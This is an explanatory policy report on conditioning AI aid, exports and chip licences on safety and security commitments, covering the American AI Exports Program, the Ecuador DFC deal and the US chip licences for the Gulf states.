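# Conditioning AI Capacity-Building Aid on Safety and Security Commitments

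## What conditional aid is, and what a donor of AI can ask for

Conditional aid is help that a government or an international lender gives to another country on terms about the recipient's conduct. The help may be a grant, a cheap loan, a lower tariff or access to a technology that the recipient cannot easily make. The terms have ranged from balancing a budget to renouncing nuclear weapons. Development economists call the practice conditionality. The best-known example is the World Bank, a public lender to poorer countries, which made loans on condition of economic reforms that borrowers often did not carry out.

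Donors have recently begun to offer artificial intelligence. The United States promotes full packages of American chips, models and software abroad, and China offers developing countries training, models and infrastructure. Development banks have started too. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that in October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were putting their joint AI 10 Billion Initiative into practice, beginning with five countries. Any of these donors could attach conditions, including some that address the risks of AI, such as guarding chips against smugglers or testing a system before a ministry relies on it. These conditions can fail in two ways. A country may agree to them and not comply, or it may comply but would have done the same without the aid.

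### What AI capacity building includes

AI capacity building is help that lets a country use, adapt, build or govern AI. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres divides it into foundations and enablers. The foundations are computing power (with the electricity and internet connections it needs), data sets, models and skills. The enablers are chiefly a national AI strategy and cooperation with other countries. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84 per cent.

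Guterres also sorted countries into five tiers. In tier 0, connections are unreliable, usable data are scarce and hardly anyone in government or business understands AI. In tier 1, universities or ministries have basic computing equipment and run pilot projects in fields like health and farming. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. He proposed a voluntary fund, starting at $1 billion to $3 billion, that would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

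A country can gain from AI without building a rival to the leading American or Chinese models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, made this the main point of a brief in November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the panel saw three routes, which were to use existing systems, adapt openly available models, or build from scratch. The panel thought a country could adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and well-chosen local data. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the same work, mentions documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture.

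Governments also want AI help because they fear being left behind. Between April and June 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South (Boechat, 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*). A UN panel warned in July that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit systems they increasingly depend on (The Next Web, 2026). A government that wants AI in order to depend less on foreigners will scrutinise any conditions a donor attaches.

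### Aid, exports and permissions

Only part of this help is aid in the strict sense. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, counts a transaction as official development assistance if it comes from a public agency, mainly aims to promote the development and welfare of poorer countries, and is concessional, meaning a grant or a loan on terms much softer than the market's. A free course for civil servants and a grant for a university computing cluster easily fit this definition, but military equipment does not count.

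Subsidised exports, export licences and trade preferences are not aid in this sense. A government subsidises an export by lending cheaply or insuring a sale so that its own firms win the contract. The buyer may benefit a good deal, but the main purpose is to sell. An export licence involves no government money. It lets a firm sell something abroad that the law would otherwise bar it from exporting, and the buyer pays full price. A rich state with no claim on development aid may still badly want a licence. A trade preference is a lower tariff on a country's goods than other countries' goods face.

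A government can attach conditions to all four, since it can withhold or withdraw each of them. They differ in who loses when the government withdraws them. Cancelling a grant saves the donor's treasury money, whereas cancelling a chip licence means the donor's own chipmaker loses a customer.

Tied aid is one kind of conditional aid. IATI, which publishes a common standard for aid data, defines it as official grants or loans that restrict the recipient to buying goods from the donor country or a narrow group of countries. According to Devex, donors may still report this money as official aid. Tying determines whose firms get the money, while most other conditions concern what the recipient's government does. In AI aid, the two overlap. A rule that the recipient must use the donor's chips and cloud services is a form of tying, but the donor can defend it as a security measure because it keeps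 a rival's equipment out of the network.

### Before the money or after it

An ex ante condition is a requirement that a country must meet before it receives any benefit. An ex post condition is a promise that it makes in return for a benefit and must keep once the benefit starts to arrive. CGD's *Does the MCC Effect Exist?* (2013) uses "ex ante" in this sense for the entry test of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency that gives large grants to poor countries with good scores on published indicators. This is the more common usage, but some economists reverse the terms. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, writing on VoxEU, describe the same agency's grants as "ex-post rewards" because the money comes after the reform.

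The distinction between the two is less clear when a donor pays in instalments. Guterres suggested borrowing a method from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. A country's results under one instalment then help determine whether it qualifies for the next. The targets he had in mind were steps in building capacity. He did not propose paying for restraint or caution in the use of AI, though the method would suit that too.

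### Guarding the technology and limiting its harm

A donor of AI can ask for two kinds of promise. The first, a security commitment, is to protect the technology from theft, smuggling or use by barred parties. For example, the owner of a data centre might agree to let inspectors count the chips and not to resell any without permission. This guards against diversion, the transfer of controlled goods to a forbidden user. A company that hosts a proprietary model might agree to strict controls on its staff and servers to prevent anyone from copying the model's trained parameters.

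A safety commitment is a promise to limit the harm that AI systems may do, whoever runs them. A government might agree that its ministries will assess the risks before using AI to decide welfare claims. It might also agree to test chatbots in the country's own languages before putting them into public services. Such tests are useful because, according to UNIN's summary, users can get round a model's protections more easily in some languages with little training data than in English. Test questions that native speakers help to write would show where those protections fail.

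Many donors will care more about security than safety, because a smuggled chip strengthens the donor's rival, while a bad welfare algorithm hurts the recipient's citizens, who have no vote in the donor country. A donor that wants its firms to sell widely may even regard a testing rule as an obstacle. A development agency that hands out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will care more about safety. It has no secret parameters to protect, but it will have to answer for a harmful public service that it paid for. Donors have the strongest interest of their own in safety where harm crosses borders, as when somebody uses a poorly protected model to attack a foreign bank.

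Safety commitments in particular face two practical difficulties. First, some donors would be asking for things they do not do at home. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that only 39 per cent of member countries require a risk assessment before a public body deploys an AI system. Second, compliance is hard to check. Inspectors can count chips, but whether a ministry tested a system properly is a matter of judgement, and a form marked "tested" is weak evidence that it did.

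### The bargain in two steps

The political scientist Fearon set out the standard way to think about such deals in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Fearon models cooperation between states as two linked phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, where either side does better in any one round by cheating but risks losing the other's cooperation in later rounds. A much simpler version, in which only the recipient chooses, is enough to analyze AI aid.

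In the first step the recipient decides whether to sign. Call the value of the package V, the cost of the commitment C and the outside option O, which is the best offer the country can get elsewhere if it refuses. The country signs if

V − C > O.

The numbers here and below are illustrative. If an aid package is worth 100 to a recipient and the attached commitment lowers that value by 30, signing is worth 70. Signing is then better than a rival offer worth 60 with no conditions, but worse than one worth 80.

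In the second step the country has signed and decides whether to keep its word. Call the benefits it still stands to lose B, and the chance that a breach is both found and punished p. It keeps its word if

p × B > C.

Suppose all 100 is still to come. If p is 0.2, a breach costs the country 20 on average and saves it 30, so the country gains by breaching. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 50 and the country does better to comply. The break-even point is 0.3. Because p is the chance that a breach is both detected and punished, good inspectors alone may not be enough. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of breaches but the donor punishes only a quarter of those it learns of, p is 0.2.

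The simple version leaves out several things that mostly favour the recipient. B covers only aid that has yet to arrive. If the donor delivers 75 of the 100 in the first year, and most of the cost of compliance comes later, the remaining 25 is less than the cost of 30, and the recipient does better by breaching even when punishment is certain. The outside option can also matter again after a breach. A country that loses the 100 but can then take the rival's offer of 60 is only 40 worse off, so p has to exceed 0.75 before complying is the better choice.

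Weak enforcement also affects which countries sign. With p at 0.2, a country that means to cheat values the deal at 80, while one that means to comply values it at 70. If a rival offer is worth 75, only the country that means to cheat will sign. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that nobody expects the donor to check.

Outside options for ordinary development aid are often poor. Portela (2026) tested how different regimes withstand pressure and found that wealth helps a country resist economic sanctions but not the suspension of aid, reasoning that a country can reroute its trade while "substitute donors are rare". That finding probably applies poorly to AI, because there are two large national suppliers, open-weight models are free to download, and UN bodies are trying out other routes. *UN agency and DFINITY launch soverign AI pilots for governments* (Sabin, 2026) reports on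 one meant as an alternative to the big cloud companies. The most advanced chips are the hardest part of the package to replace, so they give a donor the most leverage.

### Why donors let breaches pass

Donors quite often keep paying recipients who fail to meet the conditions of their aid. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) defines conditional aid as paying a recipient "to do something it would otherwise not do", and points out that the contract is credible only if the donor has a reason to stop paying when the recipient fails to deliver. Aid agencies usually lack such a reason, because parliament allots money to a country before officials decide whether to release it. By then the money has no other use, and unspent funds may lead to a smaller budget next year. Svensson cites a study of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which many country departments paid out as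 much as 40 per cent of their annual funds in the last two months of the year.

If that account is right, we would expect payments not to depend on performance. In data on 200 reform programmes, Svensson found no correlation between the share of promised money that lenders paid out and the recipient's reform effort. Svensson calls the evidence preliminary, but individual cases fit the pattern. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher recount that Kenya promised the World Bank the same agricultural reforms in four rounds of negotiation over 15 years and backtracked each time after the money came.

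As a remedy, Svensson proposed giving a group of countries one pot of money and dividing it by relative performance, so that every payment to a weaker performer visibly reduces what a better one receives. This approach would suit chips in short supply, since a chip that one buyer forfeits can go straight to another.

Strategic and commercial interests, like bureaucratic ones, discourage donors from suspending aid. Swedlund (2017) surveyed donor officials, using a technique that hides individual answers to encourage candour, and argues in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?* that suspension depends on the agency's own incentives as well as the government's strategic interests. Mertens (2024), in *Carrots as Sticks*, holds that suspending aid works better than economic sanctions, partly because a suspension saves the donor money while sanctions cost it money. By that logic,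 a donor that supplies AI through exports and licences is in a weaker position, because punishing the recipient means losing sales. Svensson observes that suppliers already have an outsized influence on aid because they, unlike the beneficiaries, can lobby the donor's politicians.

Donors sometimes carry out a threat to cut aid, and it can work. In the early 1990s Western donors cut aid to Malawi by about 23 per cent to make its ruler, Hastings Banda, accept democratic reform. Banda had used aid to keep his supporters loyal and gave in quickly, according to Devpolicy (2018). The article adds that a government under such pressure can turn to another donor.

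Donors also break promises, which gives recipients reason to doubt that aid will arrive and weakens the threat to withhold it. AidData notes that many donors backed out of their commitments after the 2008 financial crisis. If a country expects only half of a promised 100 to arrive and p is 0.5, its expected loss from not complying is 25, which is less than the 30 that compliance costs.

### Why good behaviour is not proof

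Even if all of a donor's recipients guard their chips and test their systems, they might have done so without the aid. Additionality is the part of a recipient's behaviour that the aid caused. It is hard to observe because nobody can see how the same country would have behaved without the aid.

The bargain itself makes the problem worse, because the countries most likely to sign and comply are those for which the commitment is easiest to keep. At the extreme, C is zero because the government already planned to do what the donor asks. Both inequalities then hold easily, and the aid does not change the government's conduct. Ex ante conditions add to the problem, since they select countries that already behave well. Evidence on reform programmes is consistent with this. Svensson, citing earlier work with David Dollar, concludes that reform depends largely on the recipient's own institutions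 and politics.

In a hypothetical case, nine of ten countries that receive AI aid test their public systems, but eight of those nine were already doing so before the first payment. The aid therefore persuaded at most one government to start testing. If four of ten countries without aid also test theirs, comparing the two groups would wrongly credit the aid with persuading five.

Researchers try to get round this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher measured how much corruption control improved in countries with a realistic chance of winning American grants, then compared this with the change in other countries over the same years. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups. It still assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the aid. Nobody can check that directly, and it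 may be false if governments already about to reform are the ones that seek the grants.

A study that counts only kept promises can also understate aid's effect on policy, because aid may shift policy slowly, through advice and contact with foreign officials, without anyone enforcing a condition. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, accepts that conditions will not produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but argues that aid has still had beneficial effects on policy choices.

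## The American programme for exporting full AI packages

The American AI Exports Program is a US government scheme that helps American companies sell AI abroad. Most of its help is export promotion and falls outside the OECD's definition of aid, although it can draw on public loans and some grants. President Trump created it on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI, to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, and to have American standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide along with the technology.

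Nearly all of the programme's rules bind the companies that sell the technology, although that last aim might suggest that buyers accept some American rules in return for it.

### From the order to 33 consortia

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, after which it had to invite proposals from groups of companies. In October 2025 Commerce put 28 questions to the public and received 238 comments. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it asked whether to create a "trusted partner" status for foreign companies and countries, and what a country that wanted to buy a package should have to do to earn it. Buyers would have had to meet this condition before purchase, and Commerce could have written safety requirements into it.

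*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) does not include a trusted-partner status. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, opened the call on 1 April 2026 to "pre-set" consortia, meaning standing teams of companies that can offer foreign buyers a complete package at any time. Applicants did not need to have a customer in mind. Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

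Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, about two months later than the call's timetable implied. They are led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because it now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

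The other 45 applications may have failed or may still be under review. Commerce set no quota and committed to designating every proposal it found to be in the national interest. Its *FAQs* list some grounds for refusal, such as a criminal investigation into whether people linked to a member broke export controls. Rejected applicants may revise their proposals and reapply.

A second route opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form to pursue a single deal and which need to supply only the parts it requires.

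### What a package must contain

A pre-set consortium must cover five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

A buyer does not have to take all five layers, and Commerce committed to interpreting them broadly. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), for example, describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure. The company's Informatica software manages the data, and the AI agents use either Salesforce's models or other companies'. A government could probably buy all this as a subscription without importing any advanced chips.

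If at least 51 per cent of the hardware layer's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, Commerce presumes that the package meets the content part of its national-interest test. For a hardware layer worth $200 million, the threshold is $102 million. If that layer included $120 million of chips and servers from Asian factories, its American share would be 40 per cent at most. The package would lose the presumption, but Commerce could still designate it. Commerce may also refuse a package that meets the threshold.

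The rules on ownership are stricter. Members, subcontractors and local partners may not come from a "country of concern", a term that Congress defined in the 2026 defence authorisation act. A country of concern, or its companies or citizens, also may not hold a majority of the shares or votes in any of them. The list includes Russia and Iran, but China is the one that matters commercially. The law firm Simpson Thacher told clients in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) that they would have to examine their own links to Chinese technology and those of their contractors and partners. It expected the rule to affect collaboration even among companies that never join a consortium.

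The ban also covers firms in the buyer's own country. An African software firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company cannot install or maintain an American package, but a firm with a 40 per cent Chinese stake can apparently take part. The wording is stricter for owners of AI models, as it omits the word "majority" and requires at least 51 per cent American ownership. A consortium may build on a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company adapts and supports it, but Commerce will not accept a Chinese model.

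Oddly, the call is looser about Chinese hardware. It requires applicants to disclose any hardware-layer product from a country of concern but does not ban such products outright. An ordinary component from a Chinese factory therefore seems to be allowed, as long as its maker is not a member, subcontractor or local partner.

In "exceptional cases", Commerce can let a foreign company supply most of the hardware layer or provide the models, but only in a package for the company's own country. Commerce calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. The exception can override the rules on American hardware and American-owned models, but not the bar on members and partners from countries of concern. Commerce evidently cares more about keeping China out of the packages than about filling them with American goods.

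The lead company must describe how the consortium will protect the system and users' privacy, and name the standards it will follow. The call mentions two publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing the risk of attack, and Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum security controls for federal computer systems. Comparable foreign frameworks are also acceptable. These standards are meant to keep intruders out of a system, and following them would not reveal, for example, that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili. The call does not mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which does deal with that kind of harm.

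The part of a package that most resembles capacity building is optional. Applicants may add training for local workers and describe the electricity or fibre-optic cable the buyer would need, but Commerce requires neither.

### What designation brings

A designated package goes on what officials call a menu, which American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium behind it may also get introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, faster review of export licences and referrals to public lenders. The Commerce Department promises "one or more" of these when its officials judge that they serve the US interest. It does not promise a licence, a loan or a customer, and it keeps the right to back a rival consortium or a company outside the programme.

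The money would come from agencies other than Commerce. Executive Order 14320 cites the laws behind the financing tools, which correspond to three agencies. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their bank loans. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects, mainly in poorer countries, and insures investors against political risks such as expropriation. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance. A group under the Secretary of State coordinates them, but each agency applies its own lending rules, and Commerce can only refer applicants to them.

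Of these, the Trade and Development Agency's money looks most like aid. If the agency paid for a study of a poor country's first public data centre and an American consortium then won the work, the result would be close to tied aid.

Designation helps the consortium directly and the buyer only indirectly, so the government has little to take away from the buyer. It could stop promoting the package, but that would hurt the American company. The call also contains no procedure for withdrawing a designation, though officials can decline to help with any particular deal.

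### Who has to promise what

Commentators often describe these packages as AI with security conditions attached, and the seller does face such conditions. It must show who owns its partners, explain how it will protect the system and describe how it complies with export law.

The United States imposes security conditions on buyers mainly through export licences. When a sale needs a licence, the American company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bureau can attach terms on who may use the chips, for what purpose, and whether the buyer may pass them on. The company must tell the buyer which terms apply to the buyer, and the bureau can require the buyer to acknowledge them in writing. If the buyer breaks the terms, the bureau can bar it from receiving more American technology.

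Buyers would have to make these security promises even without the programme, because a company selling chips to the same customer outside any consortium needs the same licence. Designation only moves a consortium's application up the queue. A subscription like Salesforce's might involve no chip licence for the buyer.

The United States makes its heavier demands on foreign governments through other channels. Qatar, for example, secured tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips through a government-to-government deal that the Commerce Department (2026) announced in November, and the State Department brings partner countries together on secure supply chains under the name Pax Silica. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of its new chip rule.

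Buyers also take on duties through ordinary contracts. Companies that sell access to AI models usually forbid certain uses, such as writing malicious software, and can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. These terms come closer to a safety commitment than anything else in a package. But the company writes them, decides whether to enforce them and loses revenue if it does. They also bind the ministry that signed the contract without committing the government to any policy.

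The call does not require a buying government to make any safety commitment, such as testing a system before using it on the public, reporting accidents or ruling out certain uses. Commerce Department officials refer to "trusted foreign buyers" on the department's *AI Consortia* page, but the programme's rules do not define the term. Officials decide case by case how much help to give, so they could still ask for a commitment privately. The DFC might be able to do this more easily, because its founding law already requires it to assess projects that could do serious environmental or social harm. It could ask about an AI system's effects in the same assessment.

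If officials did want safety commitments, a full package would be a better way to secure them than a one-off grant, because the buyer receives much of its value over time. Suppose a package is worth 100 to the buyer, of which 40 is hardware delivered at once and 60 is cloud service and support spread evenly over five years. A testing duty costs the buyer 6 a year. After the hardware arrives, a buyer that is cut off still loses 12 a year, whereas one that had taken only the hardware would lose nothing. The buyer of the full package therefore does better to comply as long as the chance of being caught and cut off is above one half, and that threshold stays the same until the contract ends. The calculation assumes that the buyer cannot switch to another cloud company and that the US government is willing to tell an American firm to stop serving a paying customer.

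### Ecuador, 2021

The US government has previously linked finance to a buyer's choice of suppliers through the DFC, one of the institutions behind the AI programme. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the DFC signed a framework agreement with Ecuador, which owed billions of dollars to Chinese state banks. According to press reports at the time, the DFC would provide up to $3.5 billion, which Ecuador could use to repay Chinese loans early. In return, Ecuador would keep Chinese companies out of its telecom networks. It made that promise through the Clean Network, a State Department campaign to get countries to exclude suppliers such as Huawei. Adam Boehler, then head of the DFC, presented the arrangement as a new model.

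A framework agreement sets terms for later loans but does not itself provide any money. Joe Biden took office a few days after the signing, and Guillermo Lasso became Ecuador's president in May. The refinancing appears never to have happened. In September 2022 Lasso's government renegotiated its debts with the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, and it would have had much less to renegotiate if American money had already paid off those loans. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out a smaller payment. In 2023 the DFC insured a separate Ecuadorian debt refinancing that raised money for conservation around the Galápagos Islands.

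The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a country will keep a promise of this kind after it has been paid, because the payment probably never came. In the earlier inequality, p × B > C, B was close to zero, so Ecuador had little to lose by ignoring its side of the deal. The case does show that a government in debt will sign. Joining a diplomatic campaign required little of Ecuador at the time, and the expensive step of replacing equipment lay in the future.

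The deal also required Ecuador to exclude Chinese suppliers from its own networks, whereas the AI programme excludes them only from the package. Under the call for proposals, a country whose mobile network runs on Huawei equipment can buy an American package and keep that equipment. A licensing officer might object if Chinese engineers could reach the chips, but the objection would be based on export law.

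### The critics' case and the programme's answers

Even the programme's commercial effect is in doubt. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. This is the problem of additionality again, applied to sales instead of a recipient's conduct. The designations give some reason for the worry, since Microsoft and IBM were selling to foreign governments long before 2025, and Salesforce told Stan's publication that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If such a company closes another sale after appearing on the menu, it will be hard to tell whether being on it helped.

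Commerce's call required each applicant to name its target markets and the foreign competition there. A proposal has a stronger case where American involvement can change the decision of a buyer who is choosing between an American product and one from a country of concern. This is the right test of whether the programme produces extra sales, but it is weak in practice because applicants make the argument about their own markets, Commerce uses no fixed scoring, and it may designate a package for any market. Once sales begin, better evidence could come from comparing how often buyers choose American systems in markets where diplomats pushed the packages and in similar markets where they did not.

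Before the call came out, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the government to spend public money on exports that the private market would not deliver (CNAS, 2025). It recommended concentrating the money on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than the country's strategic importance warrants. Some of these sales would be less profitable. For example, a poor country with an unreliable power grid might be an important place to compete with China even if exporters would earn little there.

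A complete package may be too big for such a country. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has argued for smaller packages for poorer countries. UNIN's brief describes benefits from narrow tools in health and farming, which also supports that argument. A health ministry with a few servers and no AI staff may need an adapted model, some data work and a year of training. Under the April call, a company that could offer only those things did not qualify by itself, and the training was optional.

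The on-demand route partly answers this objection, because a consortium can now bring only the layers a deal needs. But it requires a specific deal to exist already, so a ministry needs a budget and a project to use it. A ministry that does not yet know what it wants needs help like the Trade and Development Agency's studies. How much the agency will pay for these studies is not settled, since Commerce guarantees no financing.

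Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin have raised another concern, dependence. A country that gets its chips, cloud, models and security from one foreign source gives that source's government considerable influence over it. For instance, American officials could refuse a licence for replacement chips or order a cloud company to stop serving a customer. The executive order treats dependence as a danger when the supplier is an adversary of the United States, but many governments would also worry about depending on the United States.

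The administration replies that its packages increase a country's control over its own technology. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". The claim about control is partly true, since a buyer can keep a data centre on its own soil, hire local partners and, in exceptional cases, have its own national company supply the models. It can also buy one layer and get the rest elsewhere, because the call does not require buyers to deal only with Americans. But the buyer will still need American chips, and will have to replace them every few years.

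The dispute over sovereignty also bears on safety. A country that wants to control how AI affects its citizens may want to regulate American systems as well as buy them. The executive order makes the Secretary of State responsible for helping partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules and for analysing foreign regulations that may make American products less competitive. A law that required independent testing before a public body could use an AI system might well be treated as one of those regulations. Discouraging such laws could also reduce American sales. *America's AI Export Strategy*, an essay from NYU's Development Research Institute, argues that Washington should accept other countries' right to regulate and tax, as long as they do not discriminate, because dismissing their concerns may push them towards Chinese alternatives.

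## Chip licences for the Gulf states and the conditions attached

The clearest examples of trading AI technology for security commitments are American deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. All three are rich countries that buy the technology, and none is on the OECD's list of countries eligible for development aid. They also promise to invest in the United States, so money flows in the opposite direction from aid.

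Washington has been able to withhold chips from the three Gulf states partly because all three were on D:4, an old list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security enforced its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An Emirati data centre therefore needed a licence for chips that a Malaysian one without a Chinese parent could import freely.

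American officials fear that China could gain from chips in the Gulf if a dealer ships them on, someone inside a data centre copies what is stored there, or a Chinese company rents the computing power over the internet. The usual conditions address these risks with rules on physical and remote access and with "know your customer" checks, which require the operator to establish who is really renting its machines.

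### Microsoft and G42, 2024

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42.

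By then G42 was already reducing its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep its American partners otherwise. In February 2024 G42 said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, which had reportedly included a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says it covers data-centre security, compliance with export law, customer checks and the responsible use of AI. The last item is the closest thing to a safety commitment in any of the Gulf deals, but the text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict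 its terms are.

Microsoft had the initial responsibility for enforcement. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. This arrangement did not depend on Emirati courts, but it required Microsoft to enforce terms against a company it partly owned, and a public dispute would have hurt its own investment. The Commerce Department had the stronger sanction because it could refuse licences for further chips.

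G42 changed its behaviour, and its chief executive said the reason was access to American technology. Few aid programmes have such good evidence of additionality. The change also began before the investment, so G42 was in effect meeting an ex ante condition. But outsiders cannot confirm that all the Chinese equipment is gone. Press reports in 2024 also said that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over managing G42's China fund. If so, part of G42's withdrawal from China was a transfer of business from one of the sheikh's companies to another.

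In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 extended their partnership to Kenya, which, unlike the Gulf states, receives aid. They announced a $1 billion project that included a data centre, cloud services and research on AI in local languages, according to the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*. Kenya would thus get computing power from companies that had made their security promises to Washington and Abu Dhabi. The same paper warns that an overly protective American policy could lead the Gulf states to turn to the markets of US adversaries.

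### The 2025 agreements and the first licences

In May 2025 President Trump visited all three states. The UAE and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, whose preliminary version would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE promised to bring its rules against chip diversion closer to American ones and to match its new domestic data centres with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States.

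The first large licences came months later. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it received permission to ship chips to the UAE with computing power equal to about 60,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. According to press reports, the Commerce Department held back other licences until the UAE settled the details of its American investments. If those reports are right, officials delayed shipments over money rather than security. An investment is easier to check than a data centre's access controls, and brings the administration political credit at home.

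Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership in November 2025, during a visit to Washington in which the crown prince raised the kingdom's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor. The public knows little about these requirements because American law keeps the terms of individual export licences confidential.

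A change of behaviour is harder to see in Saudi Arabia than at G42. Humain was founded only in May 2025 and had no Chinese equipment to remove. Its chief executive reportedly promised not to buy from Huawei, but a new company with American suppliers gave up very little by doing so. The promise also applied only to Humain. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and no published condition of the American licences requires the Saudi government to close it.

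### The UAE's new status in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the bureau upgraded the UAE's standing in US export law through the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule removed the country from D:4 and from D:3, the equivalent list for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into A:5, a group made up mostly of NATO members and other close partners. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier states agree on which sensitive goods to control.

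For advanced chips, the bureau kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole but exempted certain recipients. Emirati government agencies are exempt, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, are also exempt, along with their subsidiaries. The only exempt Emirati companies are G42 and Core42. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

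Licence-free access weakens the bureau's main way of setting conditions, because it normally writes them into the licence. The rule does not list any duties for approved recipients to guard their chips, control remote users or check customers. Those duties are presumably set out in the 2025 framework and in agreements with each company, which are not public. The exemption also removes an occasion for other agencies to object, because the Defense and Energy Departments normally review export licence applications but have no stated role in the new approvals. Licences for G42 had been contentious in Washington because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would now be no room for that debate inside the administration.

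Approved companies still may not supply prohibited users or uses. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive trade. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets this as the bureau's response to concerns about diversion.

The approval of G42 and Core42 also expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming American would involve, such as moving a headquarters or selling a majority of the shares. The expiry date is still useful because, unlike the aid payments that Svensson studied, the approval ends unless officials act to continue it. This safeguard will fail if the bureau renews the approval routinely.

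### Compliance or alliance

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the upgrade twice on the same day. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), begins with the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that started in February. The UAE's commitment to preventing diversion appears only in the next paragraph, again after the military partnership. The longer explanation in the Federal Register likewise covers Iran and its allied militias, Epic Fury, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States before it turns to the UAE's own export controls.

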